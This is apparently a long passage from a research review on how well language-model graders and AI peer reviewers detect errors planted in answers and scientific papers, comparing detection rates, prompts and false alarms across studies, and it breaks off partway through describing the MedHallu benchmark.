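The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo answer questions and complete writing tasks, then add errors from 22 categories to its answers. Seventeen graduate students checked the altered answers and kept an error only if they thought it should lower the score. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain errors. The other 516 contain changes, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the score.

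These are examples from seven of the categories:

| Category | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Toxicity | Tocixity |
| Grammar | This is good | This are good |
| Wrong entity | Poland | London |
| Wrong number | 1987 | 1887 |
| Reversed fact | will have | wont have |
| Calculation | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Wrong formula | πr² | 2πr |

The spelling and grammar errors are in long pieces of writing, the factual errors are in answers to factual questions, and the last two kinds are in worked solutions. Any comparison between the categories is therefore also a comparison between different tasks.

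The graders were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading. The researchers used three ways of grading, though not every model did all three:

- **One answer alone.** The grader scores the original and the altered answer separately. It detects the error if the altered answer gets a lower score.
- **Two answers compared.** The grader sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and detects the error if it picks the original both times.
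- **Comparison with a reference.** The grader sees the original as a model answer and scores the altered one. It detects the error if it gives less than full marks.

None of these requires the grader to point out the error, so "detection" here means a change in the score or verdict.

### Detection by category

The table shows the percentage of each kind of error that GPT-4-Turbo detected, calculated from the counts in Doddapaneni and colleagues' appendix. When it graded one answer alone, GPT-4-Turbo also had to explain its score. When it compared two answers, the researchers told it which quality to judge, and this prompt gave the best results of the five they tried.

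| Error | One answer | Two answers | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 20 | 11 | 86 |
| Grammar | 43 | 37 | 89 |
| Wrong entity | 49 | 69 | 91 |
| Wrong number | 41 | 61 | 92 |
| Reversed fact | 53 | 67 | 100 |
| Calculation | 75 | 72 | 96 |
| Wrong formula | 75 | 73 | 99 |
| All 1,884 errors | 51 | 52 | 79 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo detected most of the errors in calculations and formulas but at most a fifth of the spelling errors. It detected grammar errors about as often as factual errors when it graded one answer alone, but much less often than factual errors when it compared two.

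The weaker graders don't show such a clear order. When grading a single answer, Claude 3 Opus lowered its score for 13% each of spelling and grammar errors and 11% of wrong numbers. Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its score for 32% of grammar errors and 15% of wrong numbers. Both did much better on calculation errors, with Claude 3 Opus lowering its score for 60% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 54%.

FBI shows that graders can respond to some flaws other than those in content. When grading answers one at a time, GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score for 82 of 91 answers that the researchers had made incoherent, but for only 18 of 71 in which they had put events or arguments in the wrong order.

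GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for 29% of the harmlessly altered answers but lowered it for only 20% of the misspelled ones, so even some of those drops may have had nothing to do with the spelling. The comparison isn't exact, because a paraphrase changes far more text than a misspelling does.

More detailed instructions made the results worse. With a grading rubric, GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score for four of the 100 misspelled answers. The rubric used a scale from 1 to 3, so the smallest possible deduction was half the range, and a grader might reasonably decide that a misspelling didn't deserve that much. But a scale from 1 to 5 improved detection only slightly.

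### What a reference answer adds

GPT-4-Turbo's high detection rates with a reference conceal large differences in how much it took off. This table shows how many altered answers received each score out of 10:

| Error | 10 | 9 | 8 | Below 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 14 | 72 | 4 | 10 |
| Grammar | 10 | 51 | 9 | 22 |
| Wrong entity | 8 | 16 | 16 | 47 |
| Wrong number | 6 | 21 | 15 | 32 |
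| Reversed fact | 0 | 11 | 4 | 76 |
| Calculation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 131 |
| Wrong formula | 1 | 12 | 1 | 74 |

Most misspelled answers lost exactly one point, while most answers with a reversed fact or a wrong calculation lost at least three. The grader seems to detect spelling errors and penalize them as minor. Many people would also consider them minor, and researchers who plant errors in scientific papers treat typos as the mildest kind.

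A reference also makes false alarms more likely. GPT-4-Turbo deducted points from 37% of the answers with harmless changes, and Llama 3 deducted points from 87%. Llama 3's near-perfect detection rate with a reference therefore mostly reflects how rarely it gave full marks.

Gemini gave full marks to 65% of the 100 misspelled answers but to only 33% of the harmlessly altered ones. It may have been responding to how much the wording differed from the reference instead of whether anything was wrong, since a misspelled answer matches the reference except for the misspelling, while a paraphrase differs throughout.

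Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar problem in news summaries. A grader given a correct reference summary did no better than one given only the summary it was judging. Giving the grader the original article improved its precision, but adding the reference removed 82% of that improvement. A news story has many acceptable summaries, and a good one can differ from the reference. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

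For text based on sources, giving the grader those sources improved scores more than using a better grader. On one set of factual claims, where chance is 0.5, three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a system answered that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The grader found no error until it was given the sources, one of which included a price range.

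*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing amounts of factual error in answers. It used reference-based grading because FBI had found that method the most reliable. Even with a reference, the graders' scores generally tracked the amount of error less closely than those of other automatic methods.

### Errors named but not penalized

Doddapaneni and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 read the explanations that came with unchanged scores and decide whether the grader had reported a mistake. With the basic prompt for grading one answer, GPT-4-Turbo had reported a mistake in 140 of 904 such cases, or 15%. These included 11 of the 80 answers with unpenalized spelling errors and 15 of the 34 with unpenalized calculation errors.

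Counting these cases as detections raises the rate for spelling from 20% to 31%, for grammar from 43% to 53%, and for calculations from 75% to 85%. The researchers call the improvement marginal, and most of the unpenalized errors went unmentioned. GPT-3.5 checked the explanations for any reported mistake, so some of them may have described a different mistake from the planted one.

A comparison of two prompts suggests that the scores can be a poor guide to what a grader noticed. For the 483 factual errors, the researchers used both the basic prompt and one that told the grader to look for invented content:

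| Prompt | Score lowered | Mistake only in explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 220 | 21 | 241 |
| Look for invented content | 127 | 111 | 238 |

GPT-4-Turbo's scores reflected 46% of the errors with the basic prompt and 26% with the second. When its explanations are counted too, it detected about half with either prompt. The second prompt seems to have reduced how many errors the grader penalized more than how many it detected. With a general rubric, however, the total detected also fell, to 162.

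A grader may have noticed an error even if the score didn't change. It may also have noticed errors that its explanation doesn't mention, because the researchers asked it to explain the score, not to list every fault.

Newer graders also identify errors without penalizing them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how language models and experts graded students' mathematics. In two of its worked examples, the model identified the student's main mistake but still gave too high a score. The researchers attributed this more to how the model converted mistakes into marks than to a failure to find them.

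The software around a grader can have the same effect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that a company used on agents handling customer transactions. In one batch, its automatic pass-or-fail check caught two of nine recurring problems that people had confirmed. The grader often described such problems in its comments, but its scoring categories didn't cover them and the check didn't use the comments.

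Counting every objection as a catch can also make a grader look better than it is. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two open models reviewed answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. The models objected to 62% and 76% of these answers, but objected for the right reason to only 33% and 24%. The exact figures are uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with the scoring program on only 35 of 50 test replies.

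### Bad grammar against false facts

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether judges mind factual errors more than language errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways: correctly, with factual errors, or in the style of someone learning English. They edited by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. Crowd workers, experts with degrees from English-speaking countries, GPT-4 and Claude-1 then compared the answers in pairs.

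The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If answers of type A have the rating R_A and answers of type B have R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win, counting a tie as half a win, is:

expected share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

These are the ratings for answers of about 100 words:

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
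|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated answers with several major factual errors 90 points above answers with bad grammar, which means the answers with factual errors should beat the ungrammatical ones about 63% of the time. Claude-1 also preferred the answers with factual errors. One of those answers, written by GPT-4, recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

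Wu and Aji conclude that both human and model judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers with grammatical ones, but their table supports this mainly for the models. The crowd workers' ratings for bad grammar and major factual errors are nearly tied, ten points apart. The experts rated answers with bad grammar 216 points above those with major factual errors, and also above those with several minor ones. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less precise. Both models, however, penalized spelling errors less than major factual errors.

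### Whether the two results conflict

FBI measures whether an error lowers a grade, while Wu and Aji measure which of two flawed answers a judge prefers. Their examples also differ in how many errors they contain. FBI's published examples change a word or two, but Wu and Aji's answers with bad grammar have a mistake in almost every clause. One includes the phrases "get with plenty sleep" and "you can too to connect with others". A grader could overlook a misspelling in a long essay and still give a low rating to an answer with this many mistakes.

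The results differ on which errors graders penalize more. When given a reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo in FBI deducted much more for false facts than for bad grammar, whereas the earlier GPT-4 preferred answers with major factual errors to answers with bad grammar. The number of grammatical errors could explain this, but so could the different models and tasks. Testing this would require varying the number of errors of each kind while keeping the grader and the questions the same.

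Wu and Aji's other results suggest that GPT-4 recognized the false facts but gave them too little weight. When they asked it to judge accuracy alone, the order reversed, and answers with bad grammar scored 1018, while those with major factual errors scored 794. For language alone, the scores were 560 and 995, respectively. But bad grammar also lowered the accuracy score of answers without factual errors, from 1200 to 1018.

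The researchers also read GPT-4's reasons for its overall choices and found that it sometimes preferred a long answer with major factual errors to a short correct one, even though it had noticed the errors. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), model judges likewise penalized a sarcastic tone heavily but were fairly lenient about major factual errors.

### Newer graders

No published study seems to have repeated FBI with current models, and newer tests cover only parts of the same contrast. The planted errors in *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) are the closest to FBI's. Vasava and Jiang put one error at a time into news summaries and gave each summary, with the original article, to two small graders, Themis and Prometheus. On a scale from 1 to 5, Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with a wrong entity or a reversed meaning, a 3 to those with a misspelling or a wrong number, and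 a 4 to those with a wrong verb tense. Prometheus also gave its lowest scores to summaries with wrong entities and reversed meanings.

This matches the order of severity in FBI, except for the equal treatment of misspellings and wrong numbers. But Vasava and Jiang analysed only summaries whose rating had changed, so their results don't show how often the graders missed each kind of error.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses much stronger graders and nearly the same scoring method as FBI. The researchers planted errors in long research reports and counted an error as detected if the original report got a higher score. The table compares errors of expression with errors of faithfulness, in percent detected:

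| Grader | Expression | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3 | 30.1 |

Three of the four graders did worse on expression errors, but judging by the percentages, there were only 30 of these, too few to establish a difference. The edits also had to keep the text fluent, so the expression errors were probably not misspellings or broken grammar. The test still shows that newer graders can leave the score unchanged for most errors of either kind.

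Graders have made clearer progress at finding errors in reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding faulty steps with avoiding false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Its objections were usually right, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty steps.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still had difficulty with facts. In *ReFACT* (2025), it correctly judged pairs of scientific answers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It located reversed statements with 66% accuracy and wrong entities with 47%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that models trained to score answers had more trouble with factual errors that other models had made unprompted than with errors they had been told to make.

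*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that language-model graders judged research ideas on how they were written as well as on the ideas themselves. A review called *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that graders of clinical summaries do poorly on both invented content and grammar.

In schools, a grader that ignores spelling may be doing what its designers want. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added random spelling errors to students' answers and tested an automatic grader on them. The scores hardly changed until the errors affected about 35% of the characters. The researchers welcomed this because it lets students concentrate on what they are saying. But in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), typos made a grader's marks less accurate. Ignoring spelling errors would count as a failure in FBI, because its annotators had decided in advance that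 every planted error should lower the score.

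## Errors planted in scientific papers, from subtle to blatant

AI peer reviewers write out their objections to a scientific paper, as human referees do, so researchers can check whether a review names a planted error rather than infer from a grade that the reviewer caught it. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors of three severities in 30 recent papers and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and the best on the machine-learning papers found 81%. On average, reviewers found "subtle" errors such as typos more often than "clear" contradictions, so the severity labels didn't always match how hard the errors were to find.

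### Thirty papers and 357 errors

Half of the papers were about astrophysics and half about machine learning. All appeared online in April or July 2026, after the training cutoff of every model in the study, so no model could have been trained on the correct text.

The researchers made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy had four errors: one in a citation, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one of a "general" type. Across the three copies, each type appeared once as subtle, once as clear and once as blatant. This would give 360 errors, but one paper had too few equations for the three mathematical ones. These examples come from the astrophysics papers:

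| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 16.5% instead of the cited paper's 14.3% | Simulations credited with what the cited paper observed | Upper limit on a particle's energy turned into a lower limit |
| Numbers | Range ending at 0.35 in the abstract but 0.34 in the body | "200 times speedup" from 13 hours to 6 minutes | 40% of one kind and "the remaining 75%" of the other |
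| Mathematics | Sum starting at n = 0 instead of n = 1 | Product sign instead of a summation sign | Extra square root in a standard formula from relativity |
| General | "Affect" instead of "effect" | "Contracting phase" instead of "expanding phase" | Computing cost rising steeply in the abstract but only mildly in the body |

The subtle mathematical error is similar to the off-by-one loop in `total`, but here the extra term divides by zero. A short calculation exposes the clear numerical error. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, so finishing in 6 minutes is a 130-fold speedup.

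Nearly all the errors are semantic. The syntactic ones are among the subtle general errors, which include typos, repeated words and references to a section that doesn't exist.

Some of the changes are hardly errors. One subtle citation error only removed the words "Schechter-like" from the description of a model taken from another paper. The resulting sentence is vaguer but still true, so a careful reviewer might not object to it.

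One of the researchers also repeated the judge models' grading for one paper by hand, without seeing their verdicts. The researcher and the judges agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges credited a reviewer with finding an error and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

### What the twelve reviewers found

Three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each reviewed the papers with a short prompt and a long one. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had almost 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers, also reviewed the papers with both prompts.

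Zubeldia and colleagues also built their own reviewer, Skepthical. It has separate modules for citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues, and combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other three reviewers were publicly available systems.

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The gap was about as wide on the machine-learning papers, where they found 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%. The table gives results on both sets, in percent, for the three reviewers that did best on the astrophysics papers. In the table, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code used the long prompt.

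| Papers | Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Astrophysics | Claude Code | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Machine learning | Skepthical | 53 | 91 | 78 | 84 | 77 |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 58 | 91 | 91 | 84 | 81 |
| Machine learning | Claude Code | 60 | 87 | 71 | 76 | 73 |

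The totals have margins of error of roughly five to nine percentage points, so GPT-5.5's lead over Skepthical on the machine-learning papers may be due to chance.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the public systems, found 40.7% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. The other two were small open models trained specifically to review papers, and neither found more than 3% of the errors in either field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, which mostly showed it how human referees write and evidently didn't teach it to check sums or equations.

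Strong reviewers often found different errors. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical was best at citations and Claude Code with the long prompt was best at numbers, but whether one found an error of either type was almost unrelated to whether the other found it. Combining reviewers therefore catches more errors. In Litvak's psychology papers, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors and all the systems together found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling six models raised detection from 71.6% to 83.3%. However, pooling also combines the reviewers' false alarms, which neither study counted.

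### Typos, broken references and false claims

The next table shows how detection changed with severity. It averages the reviewers in percent, leaving out the two small open models.

| Papers | Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Citations | 8.7 | 13.1 | 24.3 |
| Astrophysics | Numbers | 53.6 | 58.7 | 72.0 |
| Astrophysics | Mathematics | 47.3 | 40.4 | 59.3 |
| Astrophysics | General | 53.5 | 41.0 | 69.3 |
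| Machine learning | Citations | 21.5 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Machine learning | Numbers | 57.0 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Machine learning | Mathematics | 54.8 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| Machine learning | General | 71.1 | 45.2 | 80.7 |

Skepthical and the long-prompt versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. A blatant error did not measurably distract reviewers from the other errors in the same copy.

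In both fields, reviewers found subtle general errors more often than clear ones. Zubeldia and colleagues explain that a typo or repeated word is easier to spot than a contradiction between a paper's methods and results. They don't report a separate rate for typos, so the 53.5% and 71.1% figures also cover dead references and inconsistent symbols.

In the machine-learning papers, subtle general errors, such as typos, were much easier to find than any other subtle errors, which fits the usual finding that errors of form are easier to catch than errors of meaning. But in the astrophysics papers, reviewers found subtle numerical errors just as often as subtle general ones. The researchers set the severity levels separately for each type of error, so a subtle typo and a subtle mathematical error may not be equally hard to find.

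Graders in FBI seldom lowered a score for a misspelling, but that does not necessarily conflict with these results. A referee can list a typo among the minor corrections, while a grader has to decide whether to deduct a point for it.

Reference errors illustrate the difference between form and meaning. In one astrophysics paper, Zubeldia and colleagues removed a letter from a section's label, so the printed text referred to "section ?". In another, they redirected a reference from the correct figure to a different one in the same paper. They labelled the first error subtle and the second clear, although the second leaves no visible trace. Finding the second kind requires reading the figure, but ordinary software can find the first. A rule-based checker described in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) found 67 of 68 planted errors in which a citation command or cross-reference led nowhere, with no false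 alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. They planted errors in papers from eight fields and tested several review systems, including OpenAIReview, which reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. Running on GPT-5.5, it found these shares of the errors in 24 papers:

- flawed experiments, such as reversed cause and effect: 85.2%
- false claims: 83.3%
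- faulty reasoning in proofs and arguments: 70.0%
- local changes to mathematics, such as a flipped sign: 47.3%

Nguyen and colleagues call the mathematical changes "surface" errors because a reader can catch them within one equation, but these errors are semantic. An equation with a flipped sign is still well formed, and the researchers discarded any change that looked like a typo. Their results show that an error confined to one line can be harder to find than one that affects a whole argument, which doesn't contradict the finding about errors of form.

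Some of the mathematical changes may not have been real errors. The researchers checked 40 planted errors of all types by hand and judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Most of these seven were altered numbers or claims about results.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) graded an error's severity by its importance to the paper. They had a model map the claims, evidence and methods in each of 257 AI papers, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Reviewers found fewer of them as the distance grew. This may be because authors repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a change to one conflicts with more of the text. Clumsy editing may also have helped the reviewers, since human raters found that 34% of 50 sampled contradictions didn't fit the neighbouring sentences.

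### What raised detection

In the long prompt, Zubeldia and colleagues told models which errors to look for and how to look for them. To separate the effects of these two kinds of instruction, they wrote a 471-word medium prompt that named the four kinds of problem and gave a brief example of each. The table gives the detection rates for all three prompts and the false-positive rates on the unaltered copies, in percent.

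| Reviewer | Prompt | Astrophysics: detected | Astrophysics: false positives | Machine learning: detected | Machine learning: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 60.5 | 8.7 | 63.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 68.9 | 17.1 | 76.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3 | 3.4 | 81.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 36.7 | 1.0 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Medium | 52.5 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 10.9 |
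| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53.3 | 5.2 | 72.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 11.9 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 20.9 | 27.3 | 48.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3 | 5.6 | 51.1 | 22.7 |
| Claude Code | Short | 28.8 | 7.4 | 34.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Code | Medium | 53.1 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code | Long | 61.0 | 3.5 | 73.3 | 6.8 |

The medium prompt produced most of the improvement in detection, so the model probably missed many errors with the short prompt because it wasn't looking for that kind of error. A request for a referee report doesn't obviously include checking every sum. With the medium prompt, GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of Skepthical on both sets of papers.

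Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers with the long prompt and none with the short one, although it had the same tools both times. With the long prompt, it found 12.0 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16.4 points more of the mathematical ones than a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 with the same prompt. Claude Code had no significant advantage on the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations and numerical statements to check.

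Requiring an agent to check the cited papers worked much better than merely allowing it to. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 46.7% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while none of the other eleven reviewers found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did so when reviewing the astrophysics papers.

Retrieval gave no advantage in the machine-learning papers, partly because a knowledgeable reader could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. But the researchers estimate that this explains only about a quarter of the single models' improvement. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better.

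Skepthical's specialized checks contributed less than its design suggests. The report from its mathematics module, which uses computer algebra, identified only seven of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found in the astrophysics papers. Language models reading the whole paper found most of the others. The citation module identified 11 of 21, and usually missed the rest because it never selected the altered sentence for checking. The numerical module did best, identifying 27 of 36.

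### False alarms

Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Among those raised by the stronger reviewers, 30% were wrong on the unaltered astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning ones. Only 3% of objections about general issues were wrong. Objections about mathematics made up half of all false positives in both fields, and most of the extra ones that the medium prompt caused on the astrophysics papers.

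Skepthical had low false-positive rates of 2.8% and 4.0%, but the test may have favoured it because Zubeldia and colleagues used its own mathematics module to judge every reviewer's mathematical objections. If the module misjudges an equation, it could mark another reviewer's correct objection as false and approve a wrong objection from Skepthical based on the same mistake.

The false-positive rates are also generally less certain than the detection rates. The judge models agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error (their votes correlated at about 0.9), but much less on whether a general objection to an unaltered paper was valid (0.32 to 0.58). Nobody checked the verdicts on those objections by hand.

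Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and collected real users' votes on its comments. Users approved of 407 comments and disapproved of 283. A model classified the 283 by the likely reason for the disapproval: 109 were false alarms, 49 were trivial, 43 were unreasonable requests for detail, and 63 were correct comments that the user had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

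Rule-based software can raise false alarms too. The same checker that found almost every broken reference also searches databases to confirm that cited papers exist. A language model assessed 379 of the checker's main findings on real papers and judged 60% of them false, mostly because the search had failed to find a genuine paper by its title.

### Faulty reasoning in fluent papers

Many of Zubeldia and colleagues' errors clash with a number or definition elsewhere in the paper. A paper can also draw a conclusion that its results don't support. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted errors of this kind in 133 AI papers that conferences had accepted. They had GPT-4o-mini alter one of three parts of the argument:

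- **A finding.** A system that beat certain earlier methods now "outperforms all existing models".
- **A conclusion.** After a reported 5% gain in accuracy, the authors now mention a 7% gain that no experiment produced.
- **A result.** A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807, which weakens the support for the conclusion.

For comparison, they made harmless changes to other copies, such as adding minor spelling and grammar mistakes, switching between British and American spelling, or moving tables to the end. They then measured how each change affected the number of comments about the soundness of the research, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

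None of the automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to faulty reasoning than to the harmless changes on any of the three measures. The reviewers ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The reviewers may still have caught some errors. Dycke and Gurevych tested their measures on an artificial reviewer that always added a comment about the error and lowered the score, and the difference showed clearly in the measures. A reviewer that named one error in five would change the averages far less, and the effect would be hard to see because the reviews varied so much anyway. Even after harmless changes, two reviews of the same paper shared only 27% to 57% of their statements.

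In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) counted the individual errors instead. They used 115 papers from the same collection, each with one error, and gave a reviewer credit if its list of weaknesses mentioned the error. Three systems that prompted a large Qwen model found 15% to 21% of the errors. ProReviewer, an eight-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to investigate papers step by step, found 27%. Other trained models of the same size found 2% to 17%.

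ProReviewer chooses which section to read next and keeps a log of claims, open questions and observations. When it finds evidence for or against a claim, it updates that claim's entry, and every strength or weakness in the final review must cite a log entry. Most of its advantage over the best prompted system was on altered findings, where it found 24% and the prompted system found 9%. Both found 27% of altered conclusions.

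The log also shows what happened to some of the errors that ProReviewer missed. Fang and colleagues examined 50 missed errors of each kind. In 44% of the missed conclusions, the log recorded the inconsistency but the review listed other weaknesses instead, much as some graders described a mistake without lowering the score. If that share holds for all the missed conclusions, ProReviewer had recorded more than half of the altered conclusions:

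- reported in the review: 27%
- recorded in the log but left out of the review: 0.44 × 73% = 32%
- total: 59%

ProReviewer missed the altered results for a different reason. In about half of those cases, it accepted a statement in the text without comparing it with the changed number in a table. Twelve of the 50 missed findings reversed cause and effect. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible, so the reviewer has to work out which one the experiment supports. ProReviewer mentioned only three of the 12, and vaguely.

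### Telling reviewers to verify

Prompting models to cross-check a paper can help them find inconsistencies of this kind. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a major AI conference in 2026. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt, and 22.2% when also instructed to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and descriptions of figures with the images.

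Invalid statistical claims were the easiest errors to find with the ordinary prompt. One example is the claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", although researchers normally call a result significant only if p is below 0.05. Pixtral-Large found about two-thirds of these errors, probably because the contradiction is within a single sentence.

Neither model found any reversed trends with the ordinary prompt. In a reversed trend, a paper might say that accuracy "degrades with depth" while its tables show accuracy improving as the network gets deeper. The models may have found some of these errors with the verification prompt, which added an instruction, but Alharbi doesn't break down those results by type of error.

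The models detected fewer of the errors when they were given the figures as well as the text. When they received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures they hadn't seen. This suggests that the models often wrote what a review of such a paper would normally contain instead of checking the paper.

Alharbi used the verification prompt only on papers with planted errors, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Zubeldia and colleagues' medium prompt produced extra false positives, which is a reason to be cautious about the verification prompt too.

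### Why detection rates differ so much

Detection rates in these studies range from about 1% to 81%:

| Study | Detected | What counts as a detection |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 1% to 81% | Judge models decide that the review identifies the error |
| Litvak | 30% to 71% | A judge model matches a comment precisely to the error |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 12% to 72% | A comment quotes the altered passage and explains the error |
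| Fang and colleagues | 2% to 27% | The review's list of weaknesses mentions the error |
| Alharbi | 12% to 22% | The review gives the error's location and nature, with supporting evidence |

The figures for Alharbi are averages of two models with each prompt. The others show the weakest and strongest reviewer.

Much of the variation in detection rates comes from the model. GPT-5.5's results were fairly consistent across studies. It found 59.8% of Nguyen and colleagues' errors with a single prompt, 60.5% and 63.9% of Zubeldia and colleagues' with the short prompt, and 66% to 71% of Litvak's. The studies with the lowest rates used older or smaller models. But the prompt can matter almost as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11% to 12% of Zubeldia and colleagues' errors with the short prompt and 37% to 51% with the long one. It found 42% of Litvak's.

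The number of comments in a review also limits how many errors it can report. With the same DeepSeek model, Nguyen and colleagues found 55.8% of the errors using OpenAIReview, 31.0% using a single prompt and 20.7% using a system called coarse. They suggest that coarse did worst because it selects the five to ten most important comments instead of listing everything. A conference-style review with a short list of weaknesses, as in the ProReviewer experiment, probably misses errors for the same reason.

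Researchers also decide how difficult the errors will be. Litvak's first errors were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he replaced them with harder ones. *FLAWS* (2025) filters easy errors out of its benchmark. In papers outside machine learning, the filtering kept only 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 32% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model identified more than half of the remaining errors, even with ten guesses per paper. Detection rates from such a benchmark apply to the errors left after filtering, which may be much harder to find than those in ordinary papers.

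Missing information was especially hard to notice. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions. In one case, he removed a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. No system asked about this, though a careful referee probably would have.

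The scoring method can also change the result even when the errors are the same. The errors that Dycke and Gurevych planted had no significant effect on average reviews, but when Fang and colleagues counted how many of them other reviewers named, the share was as high as 27%. Judges also make mistakes. In a test by Teo and colleagues, their judge model recognized only 86.8% of the contradictions that a reviewer had correctly identified.

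## Wrong answers ranked by how plausible they are

Researchers used their own judgement to decide which errors were subtle in the pipe and beam problems and in the scientific papers. Other experiments measure plausibility, or vary it in a controlled way, while keeping the form of the work correct. Models generally accept a plausible falsehood more often than an absurd one. However, a wrong answer can be very convincing even if it contradicts the truth outright, and easy to reject even if it is nearly right.

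### False medical answers sorted by how many models they fooled

For *MedHallu* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues built a set of 10,000 medical questions, each with a true answer and a false one. The questions and true answers came from PubMedQA, a collection based on abstracts of medical research. They made the false answers in four steps:

1. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters receives the question, the true answer and a passage from the abstract. It writes a wrong but plausible answer of about the same length.
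2. Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) see both answers without the passage and choose the more accurate one.
3. A program checks that the false answer doesn't mean the same as the true one.
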